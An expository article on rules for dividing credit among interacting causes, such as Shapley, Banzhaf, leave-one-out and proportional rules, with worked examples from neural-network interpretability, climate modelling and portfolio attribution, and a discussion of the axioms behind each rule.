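# How rules for dividing credit among interacting causes affect conclusions about AI systems

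## Interactions between causes and the rules that divide them

Credit attribution is the task of dividing an effect among the causes that produced it. Business partners do this when they split the profit of a joint venture, and climate scientists do it when they ask how much of a past warming came from carbon dioxide and how much from shrinking ice sheets. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known solution in 1953, for players who must share what they earn together. Researchers who study AI systems now face the same problem when they ask which parts of a neural network produced an answer, which training examples caused a model's unwanted behavior, or which agent in a group made a joint task fail. Their conclusions affect what engineers monitor, remove or retrain.

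Dividing credit among causes is trivial when each cause adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. A company's profit, for example, is the sum of its divisions' profits, so each division gets credit for what it earned. It is harder to divide credit when causes interact. Some effects appear only when two causes are both present, and others appear in full when either one is. Even if experiments establish exactly what happens under every combination of causes, they can leave open how much of the joint effect belongs to each. A splitting rule settles this by turning the measurements into one number of credit or blame per cause. Several such rules are in common use, and they can rank different causes as most important.

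### Value functions and interaction terms

Here, a cause is anything that can be present or absent, such as a word in a prompt, a part of a network, a training example, or an agent. The value function v gives the size of the effect when only a given subset of causes is present. It measures the effect relative to the state in which all causes are absent, so the empty subset has the value 0. With n causes there are 2^n subsets to measure, or eight for three causes and about a billion for thirty.

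Take three causes, A, B and C. A alone gives 2, B alone gives 0 and C alone gives 5. A and B together add 8 more on top of their separate effects, while C does not interact with anything. The complete value function is:

| Causes present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 15 |

An interaction term is what remains of a joint effect after one subtracts everything that smaller subsets already account for. For a pair the calculation is short:

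m(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) = 10 − 2 − 0 = 8

For larger subsets, plain subtraction would remove the overlaps more than once, so the general formula alternates between subtracting and adding back (mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion):

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of causes in S. For all three causes the formula gives 15 − 10 − 7 − 5 + 2 + 0 + 5 = 0, which confirms that A, B and C have no interaction beyond the one between A and B. For a single cause, the term is its solo effect. The terms for all subsets of S add up to v(S), so the interaction terms contain the same information as the table. They are 2 for A, 5 for C, 8 for A with B, and 0 for every other subset.

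Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and other mathematicians call them Möbius coefficients. Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, call a pair synergistic if its term is positive, redundant if negative and independent if zero. The measurements determine the sign, and one system can have both positive and negative terms.

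Computing the interaction terms does not yet divide the credit. In the example, A's own 2 and C's own 5 are uncontroversial, and the only dispute is over how to divide the 8. This is typical. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) and *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) both show that many attribution methods for machine learning, which look quite different, start from the same interaction terms and differ in how they divide them.

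### The rules applied to the example

Leave-one-out removes one cause from the full set and records the loss. Without A the effect falls from 15 to 5, so A gets 10. Without B it falls to 7, so B gets 8, and without C it falls to 10, so C gets 5. Add-one-in adds one cause to the empty state and records the gain, so each cause gets its solo effect, which is 2 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) apply such rules to the features of an investment process. For n features, they count n + 1 simulations for either rule, against 2^n for an exact Shapley calculation.

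Neither leave-one-out nor add-one-in divides the effect in the ordinary sense, because the credits don't add up to the total of 15. The leave-one-out credits add up to 23, because removing either A or B eliminates the joint 8, so each is credited with all of it. The add-one-in credits add up to 7, because neither A nor B is credited with the joint 8. The requirement that the shares add up to the whole effect is called efficiency in game theory, and completeness or conservation in interpretability research.

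Three other rules meet this requirement by splitting the 8 between A and B. The Shapley value splits it equally. A proportional rule splits it in the ratio of the solo effects, here 2 to 0, so A gets all 8. A softmax-weighted rule gives each cause a share proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the cause's score and τ is a temperature. With the solo effects as scores and a temperature of 1, A's share is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 88%. A higher temperature would make the shares more equal.

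| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | last |
| Add-one-in | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | first |
| Shapley | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 | middle |
| Proportional to solo effects | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | middle |
| Softmax of solo effects | 9.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 15 | middle |

C has a credit of 5 in every row. Its rank moves from first to last only because the credit of A and B changes, and C doesn't interact with either of them. Someone who can inspect only one cause would pick C under add-one-in and A under the other four rules. Someone dropping the least important cause would drop C under leave-one-out and B under the other four. Dropping B loses 8 of the 15, while dropping C loses 5.

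Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because leave-one-out and add-one-in describe different experiments. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the result of removing one cause from the complete system, and add-one-in correctly predicts the result of installing one cause on its own. By contrast, A's Shapley credit of 6 doesn't match the result of adding A, which changes the effect by either 2 or 10, depending on what else is present. Under an efficient rule, the shares add up to the total effect, but a share need not match the outcome of any intervention.

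### When both causes are necessary, or either is enough

Each rule fails most clearly in two extreme cases. In an AND game, A and B each do nothing alone but together produce an effect of 1, so the interaction term is +1. In an OR game, A alone, B alone and both together each produce an effect of 1, so the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) gives examples of both in language. The phrase "raining cats and dogs" signals heavy rain only if all its words are present, whereas either adjective in "boring and disappointing" is enough to mark a film review as negative.

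| Rule | AND: credit of A, B | OR: credit of A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Add-one-in | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Proportional to solo effects | undefined | ½, ½ |
| Softmax of solo effects | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Leave-one-out counts the AND effect twice and misses the OR effect; add-one-in does the reverse. Giving causes zero credit is the worse error, because a double count still identifies the right causes. Someone who tests two redundant parts of a system by removing them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would eliminate the effect.

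Moehle and colleagues found both problems in an investment process with seven features, including five sources of return forecasts and a limit on risk. Across four measures of performance, leave-one-out mostly gave the features too little credit, because each made little difference when added to the other six, and add-one-in mostly gave them too much. Under add-one-in, the risk limit got no credit for reducing risk because the calculation added it to a benchmark portfolio that was already low in risk. The same would happen to any safeguard tested without the hazard it guards against.

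The "undefined" entry in the table comes from dividing zero by zero, and it belongs to a wider weakness of proportional rules. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, work out the version that divides every interaction term in proportion to solo effects:

credit of i = Σ m(S) · v(i) / (sum of v(j) for all j in S), summed over all subsets S that contain i

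The motivating example for this rule is a group of farmers who pool plots of unequal size. Each farmer receives a share of the harvest equal to his or her share of the land, which seems right, and the shares adjust automatically when land changes hands. But the rule requires all solo effects to be non-zero and have the same sign. The three-cause example is a borderline case because B's solo effect is 0. The formula still works, since A's solo effect of 2 keeps the denominator positive, but B can never receive any part of an interaction with A, however much depends on B's presence.

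The results are erratic when the causes' separate effects sum to nearly zero. Suppose A alone gives 0.01, B alone gives 0.03 and the two together give 1. The rule then assigns B three quarters of the total based on two measurements that are probably noise. The problem is worse when the separate effects have opposite signs. If A alone gives 3, B alone gives −2 and the interaction term is 6, the total is 7, and the rule assigns 21 to A and −14 to B. Riday and colleagues prove that no common denominator can prevent a negative share in this case, because it would have to be positive for one cause and negative for the other.

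They turn to the softmax instead, because an exponential is positive whatever the sign of its input. They use it to divide one person's standing among the several groups that person belongs to, but the same algebra applies to causes, and a softmax rule gives an answer in every case above. The answer can be odd when the interaction term is negative. Suppose A alone gives 10, B alone gives 8, and both together give 10, so that the interaction term is −8. At temperature 1, A has the larger weight, so the rule takes 88% of the deduction from A. This leaves A with 2.95 and B with 7.05, even though A can produce the entire effect alone and B cannot. An equal split of the deduction gives A 6 and B 4.

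### The two forms of the Shapley value

A common shortcut is to add the causes one at a time and credit each with the change that follows. These sequential credits always add up to the whole effect, but which cause gets the joint part depends on the order. In the three-cause example, A gets 2 and B gets 8 when A is added before B, but A gets 10 and B gets 0 when B is added before A. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. A comes before B in three of the six orders and after B in the other three, so A gets (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 and B gets (8 + 0) / 2 = 4. C gets 5 in every order, so its average is also 5.

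Many orders put the same causes ahead of i, which allows a shorter formula:

Shapley credit of i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all subsets S that do not contain i

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S precede i. For three causes, it is 2/6 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two other causes that could alone precede i, and 2/6 when i comes last.

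There is a second form, which looks unrelated:

Shapley credit of i = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all subsets S that contain i

This formula divides each interaction term equally among its members. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives a short proof that the two forms agree. When i arrives after other causes, the effect changes by the sum of the interaction terms of the subsets that i completes. So i is credited with m(S) only in orders where it is the last member of S to arrive. In a random order, each member of S has probability 1/|S| of being last, so i's average credit from this term is m(S)/|S|.

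Averaging over orders and dividing every interaction equally are the same rule, so anyone who accepts the averaging has accepted the equal division too. This is easy to miss because averaging sounds like a neutral way to treat a question of sequence that has no right answer, while equal division sounds like a substantive claim about who deserves what. It is also easy to think of cases where one partner in an interaction seems to contribute most of the effect. Game theorists have also derived this rule, the Shapley value, from short lists of requirements that no other rule satisfies.

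### Banzhaf values and other semivalues

The Banzhaf value also averages the marginal effects of a cause, that is, the changes from adding it to each subset of the others. It simply counts every subset equally:

Banzhaf credit of i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all subsets S that do not contain i

Zheng and colleagues also express the Banzhaf value in interaction terms: each member of S receives m(S) / 2^(|S|−1). For a pair, each member receives half, as with Shapley, so the three-cause example again gives 6, 4 and 5. For a term with three members, each receives a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned. The gap between the two rules widens quickly as the number of causes grows. If there are ten duplicate causes, any one of which is enough to produce an effect of 1, the Shapley value gives each a tenth. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/512, for a total of about 0.02.

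A semivalue is a weighted average of a cause's marginal effects, with weights that depend only on how many other causes are present. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that puts all the weight on the case where every other cause is present, and add-one-in is the one that puts it all on the case where none is. Across subsets of the other causes, the Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, and the Banzhaf value gives each subset the same weight. Proportional and softmax-weighted rules are not semivalues, because their weights change with the measured effects.

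A formula in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which concerns fast computation of Shapley values, makes it possible to see all four semivalues at once. Imagine that each of the other causes is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected effect of adding i is then

g(t) = Σ m(S) · t^(|S|−1), summed over all subsets S that contain i

because an interaction contributes only if all of its |S| − 1 other members happen to be there. Setting t to 0 gives add-one-in, setting it to 1 gives leave-one-out, and setting it to ½ gives the Banzhaf value. Averaging g(t) over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, since the average of t^(|S|−1) is 1/|S|.

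The expected effects of the three causes are 2 + 8t for A, 8t for B and 5 for C. C ranks first when t is below 3/8 and last when t is above 5/8. Its rank depends on how much of the rest of the system one assumes is already in place, and the rules in this group differ only in that assumption.

### Causes that come in degrees

Everything so far treats a cause as on or off. Many causes can also be half on, such as the brightness of a pixel or the strength of a signal inside a network. The Aumann-Shapley method, which economists developed for sharing costs, uses this extra information. It raises all causes together from a baseline x′ to their actual values x, at rates that make them arrive at the same time, and credits each with the small changes that it causes along the way:

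credit of i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dt, where t runs from 0 to 1 and the slope of F is taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

F is the output as a function of all the causes. In machine learning the same calculation goes by the name of integrated gradients.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show how far the path integral can depart from the ordinary Shapley value. In their example, the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, and both inputs rise from 0 to 2. If either input stays at 0, the output is 0, so the Shapley value splits the credit evenly, as in any AND game. The path integral splits it 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the even split unsophisticated and the uneven one more equitable, given what one knows about the mechanism. Their view is persuasive if the question is how strongly the output responds as each input grows. It is less persuasive if the question is what happens when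 an input is missing, because the output is then 0 whatever the exponents are.

The method therefore needs more than a value function. If the running example is written as F = 2a + 8ab + 5c, with each letter going from 0 to 1, the path integral returns the Shapley credits 6, 4 and 5. Replacing the middle term with 8a³b leaves all eight entries of the original table the same but changes the credits to 8, 2 and 5. The integral can also fail to exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention the maximum of two inputs that both rise from 0 to 1, which is an OR game. The two inputs are equal along the whole path, and the maximum has no well-defined slope where they are equal.

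### The same choice in climate science

Climate modellers developed these rules largely on their own, under the name of factor separation. *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. A modeller runs four simulations, one for each combination of high or low carbon dioxide and large or small ice sheets, to find out how much of the warming each factor caused. If the modeller changes one factor and then the other, the answer depends on the order. Stein and Alpert's 1993 method credits each factor with the effect it has alone and reports the interaction separately. A 2012 method by Lunt and co-workers averages a factor's effect over all pairs of simulations that differ only in that factor.

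With two factors, the 2012 method gives the same result as averaging over orders or splitting the interaction equally. With three factors, the 2012 formula, which is the Banzhaf value, differs from both, and its shares no longer add up to the total warming. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) gives this failure as the reason for the 2021 revision. In that revision, Lunt and colleagues proposed three repairs, including averaging over all orders and dividing each interaction equally among its factors. They found that these two agreed for up to four factors and conjectured that they always would. Jansma proved the conjecture by recognising both as the Shapley value, for which game theorists had long known the result.

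The third repair keeps the 2012 shares and distributes the missing remainder in proportion to their absolute size. Lunt and colleagues also tried using signed sizes, and the instability of proportional rules appeared again, in real data. At a small number of points on the map, the results diverged wildly because the denominator came close to zero.

The choice of rule matters more when the interactions are larger. Lunt and colleagues recalculated an earlier Pliocene study with three factors at 55,296 grid points, and the global average for each factor differed by less than 10% between methods. The interactions were small overall but larger in the North Atlantic, probably because all three factors affect the edge of the sea ice. Jansma chose a measure with a threshold, how far and for how long warming exceeds 2°C by 2100, and switched 14 factors on and off in all 16,384 combinations. The total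 effect was 141.30 degree-years, but the solo effects added up to only 108.85, so add-one-in would leave 23% of the total unassigned.

### Measuring an effect and dividing it

Every credit score depends on the choice of a value function and a splitting rule, and discussions often conflate the two. The value function defines what counts as a cause, what it means for a cause to be absent, and which effect to record. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) separate the two choices for 26 methods that explain a model's output by removing parts of its input. They describe each method by how it removes a feature, what model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the results. The first two together determine the value function, and the third is the splitting rule. Most combinations are possible, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the parts.

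When two methods disagree, the rule for dividing credit may not be the reason. One method in the survey sets part of an input to zero and records the change in the prediction, which is leave-one-out with zeros representing absence. Another, SHAP, replaces the missing part with values drawn from data and computes Shapley values. If the two rank features differently, the difference could come from how they represent absence, from how they divide credit, or from both. A fair comparison of the rules therefore has to use the same value function for each.

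The choice of what to count as a single cause also affects how credit is divided. Zheng and colleagues point out that one can treat "raining" as one unit or as the two fragments "rain" and "-ing", and that the word's credit need not equal the combined credit of its fragments. In an AND game with three causes, for example, the Shapley value gives each cause a third. If two of them are merged, the merged cause gets a half instead of two thirds. Under the Banzhaf value, merging two causes preserves their combined credit (here, a quarter plus a quarter makes a half), but the three original shares add up to only three quarters of the total.

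### The parts of a transformer

Several causes in later cases are components of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Each layer in turn adds to these vectors.

An attention head carries information from one position to another. To update a position, it uses a softmax to compute an attention weight for every position it can draw on, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each of those positions also supplies a vector called its value, which is unrelated to a value function. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight, sums the products, multiplies the sum by a matrix and adds the result to the vector it is updating. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies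 the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. At the end, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers have two common ways of making a component absent. Ablation removes the component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral one. Activation patching replaces the component's activation (the numbers it computed on the current input) with the one it computed on a different input. The two methods can give different value functions for the same component, and so can the choice between logits and probabilities.

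Suppose a model's next token will be either A or B, and two heads each add 2 to A's logit minus B's. If this difference starts at −4, the probability of A is about 2% with neither head, 12% with one and 50% with both. Each head alone adds 10 percentage points and the two together add 48, so the interaction is large and positive, and the pair resembles an AND game. If the difference starts at 0, the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%. Each head alone then adds 38 points and the two together still add 48, so the interaction is negative and the pair is closer to an OR game. Leave-one-out gives each head 38 points in the first case and 10 in the second, while add-one-in gives each head 10 in the first and 38 in the second. Measured in logits, the heads don't interact in either case, and every rule in the tables above gives each head 2.

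## What the axioms behind each rule establish

The main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one splitting rule meets four requirements, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two causes get equal credit if adding one to any subset of the others always has the same result as adding the other.
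- Null player: a cause gets no credit if adding it never changes the effect.
- Linearity: when one adds two value functions entry by entry, each cause's credit in the sum is the sum of its two separate credits. Multiplying every effect by a number multiplies every credit by the same number.

### Why the four axioms force equal division

The proof starts from the simplest kind of value function, an elementary game. Its effect is c when every member of some subset T is present, and 0 otherwise. The AND game is an example, with T = {A, B} and c = 1.

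1. A cause outside T never changes the effect, so it gets 0 by the null player axiom.
2. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so all members get the same credit by symmetry.
3. The credits add up to c by efficiency, so each member gets c/|T|.
4. Every value function is a sum of elementary games, one for each subset T with c = m(T), because the interaction terms inside any subset add up to its effect. By linearity the credits add up in the same way, so cause i gets Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

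This is the second form of the Shapley value. According to both *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (2020) and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025), linearity is the step that leads to it.

Symmetry alone often does not determine the equal shares. In the three-cause example, A alone gives 2, B alone gives 0, and the two together add another 8. A and B are not interchangeable, so symmetry permits any division of the 8. Linearity removes that freedom by making the rule treat the joint 8 as a separate game. In that game neither cause has a solo effect and the two are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares. Anyone who thinks solo effects should influence the division of the 8 is therefore rejecting linearity.

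### What each rival gives up

Leave-one-out, add-one-in and the Banzhaf value drop efficiency but keep the other axioms. All three are semivalues. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a 1981 result that semivalues are exactly the rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and a stronger form of the null player axiom. The stronger axiom says that a cause that always adds the same amount gets that amount as credit. Monotonicity means that a cause that never lowers the effect never gets negative credit. If only the ranking of causes matters, there seems to be little reason to require efficiency, which fixes what the credits add up to. The paper cites experiments in which other semivalues often ranked causes better than the Shapley value.

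Rules that give up symmetry use information from outside the value function. A random-order rule assigns a probability to each order of adding the causes and uses these probabilities to weight the average of each cause's marginal effects. The Shapley value is the special case where all orders are equally likely. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Robert Weber's 1988 theorem that any rule satisfying efficiency, linearity, null player and monotonicity is a random-order rule.

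Lee and colleagues combine two ways of choosing the probabilities. The first rules out some orders. If B is an edited copy of A and either is enough to produce an effect of 1, requiring A to come first gives A the whole 1 and B nothing, whereas the Shapley value gives each a half. The second assigns each cause a weight, and causes with larger weights tend to come later. In the three-cause example, weights of 3 for A and 1 for B put A after B three quarters of the time. A then gets three quarters of the joint 8, or 6, which brings its total to 8, and B gets 2. A larger weight can also reduce a cause's credit, because the later cause takes more of the deduction when the interaction term is negative.

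*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a still wider family, called probabilistic values, that need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. Proportional and softmax-weighted rules have their own axioms but do not satisfy linearity.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
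| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out, add-one-in, Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Random-order rules with unequal probabilities | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Proportional, softmax of solo effects | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose A and B are two components of a language model, and an engineer measures their effects on two prompts and applies the proportional rule.

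| | Solo effects of A, B | Interaction | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the credits | | | 4 | 8 |
| Credits for the summed effects | 3, 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Linearity requires the last two rows to agree, but they differ. Although the second prompt has no interaction to divide, its solo effects change the ratio the rule uses to divide the first prompt's interaction. The Shapley value gives A 5 and B 7 either way.

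Researchers usually average over hundreds of prompts. They can either compute credits for each prompt and average those, or average the effects first and divide credit once. Under a linear rule, both methods give the same result, however researchers group the prompts into batches. Under a proportional rule, the choice of method can reverse the ranking of components. Suppose components A and B have solo effects of 1 and 3 on the first prompt, with an interaction of 12, and solo effects of 6 and 2 on the second, with no interaction. Averaging the credits gives A 5 and B 7, while averaging the effects first gives A 7 and B 5. An engineer with time to inspect only one component would choose B in the first case and A in the second.

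This is a strong practical reason for linearity, but it doesn't guarantee that the averaged credits are useful. A component that adds 5 on one prompt and subtracts 5 on another, regardless of what else is present, gets an average of 0 under every linear rule in the table. Li and colleagues found a worse case. They score a ranking by adding the causes from highest credit to lowest and summing the effects after each addition. By random search, they found two value functions for four causes where the Shapley ranking for each function scores highest of all 24 possible orders. When they added the two functions, the Shapley ranking scored lowest, at −30, while the best order scored 0.

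The example shows that a ranking that is right on every prompt can become wrong when the credits are added. It is an extreme example, because two of the causes in the combined function give −5 and 3 when present alone but −16 together, and no single number per cause could describe this behavior well.

The egalitarian least core gives up only linearity. Among efficient credit assignments, it finds those that minimize the largest amount by which any subset's effect exceeds its members' combined credit, then picks the most even one. Li and colleagues propose rules that also give up efficiency, by fitting the closest non-interacting approximation to the whole value function. These rules bring back the dependence on how one groups the prompts.

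### The case for proportional shares

Cho and Joseph (2026) argue in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that equal division gives credit to variables that have no effect on the output. In their example, the output is X₁, and a second variable, X₂, is not in the function but has a correlation of ρ with X₁. The value function is the fraction of the output's variance that a set of variables can predict. This is 1 for X₁ alone, ρ² for X₂ alone, and 1 for both together. The interaction term is therefore 1 − 1 − ρ² = −ρ², and the Shapley value adds half of it to each variable's individual value. This leaves X₂ with a credit of ρ²/2, which is 0.405 at a correlation of 0.9.

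Cho and Joseph build on proportional marginal effects, a measure that Herin and co-workers proposed in 2024. It gives X₂ exactly 0. In another of their examples, a variable has a coefficient of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.9 with an important variable. Its Shapley credit is 0.2028, but its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

The improvement does not come from proportional division alone. The measure also changes the value function, from the variance that a set can predict to the variance that would be lost without it. In the first example, removing X₁ loses 1 − ρ², removing X₂ loses nothing and removing both loses 1. The solo effects are now 1 − ρ² and 0, so a proportional rule gives everything to X₁. Applied to the original value function, the same rule would give X₂ a share of ρ²/(1 + ρ²), which is more than its Shapley credit. The Shapley value is the same under both value functions.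 At a correlation of 0.9, the credit of X₂ is:

| | Variance a set predicts | Variance lost without a set |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Proportional division | 0.448 | 0 |

X₂ should get 0 credit if the question is which inputs the function uses, but not if it is which quantities to measure in order to predict the output, because X₂ is useful for prediction. Getting 0 does not require a proportional rule. The Shapley value also gives X₂ no credit if we define absence as replacing a variable with a random value that is independent of the others. Replacing X₂ then never changes the output, so X₂ is a null player.

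Proportional division also becomes unstable again as ρ approaches 1, because the loss from removing X₁ approaches 0 and the result depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. X₁ gets all the credit at every correlation below 1 and only half at exactly 1, where the two variables are interchangeable. In noisy data, the estimated loss for an unused variable is rarely exactly 0, so Cho and Joseph's own measure first screens out variables that seem inactive and divides the credit among the rest.

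### Dividing an interaction along a path

Equal division also ignores how the function behaves between the endpoints, as in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) studies how much each input contributes when several change together, such as the changes that would get a rejected loan application accepted. One of its test functions contains the product x₁·x₂², with both inputs rising from 0 to 1. Judged only by its values at the endpoints, the product is an AND game, so equal division gives each input 1/2.

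The path rule (the Aumann-Shapley integral) sets x₁ = x₂ = t. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂² = t², which integrates to 1/3 from t = 0 to t = 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which integrates to 2/3.

Belahcen and Mussard reach the same result through the Shapley value. They cut each input's rise into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate cause, compute the Shapley value of each step and add up the credits for each input. With m = 1 this is ordinary equal division. With m = 2 the shares are 5/12 and 7/12, and with m = 50 they are 0.333 and 0.667. The method satisfies all four axioms when the steps, rather than the inputs, are treated as the causes. It doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem applies to any given value function and the one used here includes the intermediate points.

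They call the 1/3 and 2/3 split the ground truth and describe equal division as biased. That claim is too strong, because the split depends on how the inputs are measured. If x₂ is the side of a square, we could instead record the area w = x₂², which also rises from 0 to 1. The product is then x₁·w, and the path rule gives each input 1/2. The 2/3 is meaningful only if there is reason to think the side, rather than the area, rises at a steady rate.

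The practical differences were modest. In a German credit dataset, the two rules ranked the changed features differently for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%), mostly where interactions were large. In an image test, Belahcen and Mussard turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of credit. The classifier's probability for a 7 passed 50% after four pixels with the path rule and five with equal division. The rules' overall scores for the same image were nearly equal, at 0.8928 and 0.8916.

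### Does efficiency undervalue redundant causes?

*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) criticizes the efficiency axiom, which requires the credits to add up to the whole effect. This requirement makes sense in economic theory because rational players join a group only if it produces more than they could produce apart. The features of a neural network don't choose whether to join a group, and many of them are redundant. Redundant features interact negatively, and dividing a fixed total among them leaves little credit for each.

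Their example has eight causes in two groups, and only the strongest cause present in each group counts. In the first group, causes 1 to 3 are worth 1 each and cause 4 is worth 4. In the second, causes 5 to 7 are worth 6 each and cause 8 is worth 7. The full effect is 4 + 7 = 11. Cause 8 has a lower Shapley value than cause 4, even though it is worth more. Cause 4 adds 4 if it arrives first in its group and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3.25 over all orderings. Cause 8 adds 7 if it arrives first in its group and only 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.5.

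Chang and colleagues propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions. They rewrite the Shapley value as a cause's solo effect plus an average of its pairwise interactions, which are the changes in its effect when one other cause is present. They keep only the positive interactions. All interactions in the example are negative or zero, so each cause gets its solo effect, as under add-one-in.

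| Rule | Cause 4 | Cause 8 | Sum over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Banzhaf | 3.125 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| Shapley | 3.25 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Aggregated Positive Interactions | 4 | 7 | 32 |

Efficiency alone does not explain the surprising order, because the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out also rank cause 4 above cause 8 and neither is efficient. Discarding the negative interactions reverses the ranking, but those interactions carry real information. Removing cause 8 causes a loss of only 1, because causes 5 to 7 can almost replace it, while removing cause 4 causes a loss of 3. The new rule correctly identifies the cause that can do most alone, but it would mislead someone deciding which cause the system most needs to keep.

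The rule also violates linearity. If two causes have an interaction of +4 on one prompt and −4 on another, each gets 2 from the first and loses nothing on the second, even though the two interactions sum to zero. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a variable when decreases in the output matter.

In their experiments, the rule's main advantage was that it produced more concentrated explanations. In a negative film review, the Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be", while their rule highlighted a whole phrase about the film being hard to take seriously. On image classifiers, a standard Shapley method sometimes scored better than their rule on their own numerical tests.

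### Efficiency as the only requirement

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, take nearly the opposite position. They regard efficiency as the one axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the credits to the quantity under study. They see little reason to insist on the others, and describe two large families of efficient rules for researchers to choose from. The Weber set consists of the random-order rules. In the Harsanyi set, the researcher chooses how to divide each subset's interaction term among its members, using nonnegative fractions that add up to 1. The Shapley value belongs to both families, since it can be computed either by making all orders equally likely or by dividing each interaction term equally among the subset's members.

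Every rule in the Weber set is also in the Harsanyi set, because it gives each member of a subset a share of the subset's interaction term equal to that member's probability of arriving last among them.

Efficiency alone leaves a wide range of divisions possible. In the three-cause example, the Harsanyi set allows A any credit from 2 to 10 and B any credit from 0 to 8. Il Idrissi and colleagues accept this because they think the choice of value function matters more. They point out that the axioms apply only to the division, and that no division can correct a poorly chosen value function.

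The same splitting rule can assign different credits when the value function changes. One example uses the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 5. One common value function is the average output given the inputs one knows. With it, the Shapley credits are 4.2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to the output minus its average of 0.8. A different value function, designed to separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of the function, gives credits of 3 and 2, so x₂ receives 40% of the total instead of none.

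The example supports their point that the value function matters, but not that it always matters more than the rule. Under the first value function, the solo effects are 6 and 1.8 and the interaction term is −3.6. Rules in the Harsanyi set can therefore give x₂ anything from −1.8 to 1.8, a wider range than the change from 0 to 2. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) claim more cautiously that the value function is often the most consequential choice.

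### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can learn from efficient credits. The theorem's two requirements are compatible, and both SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy them. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

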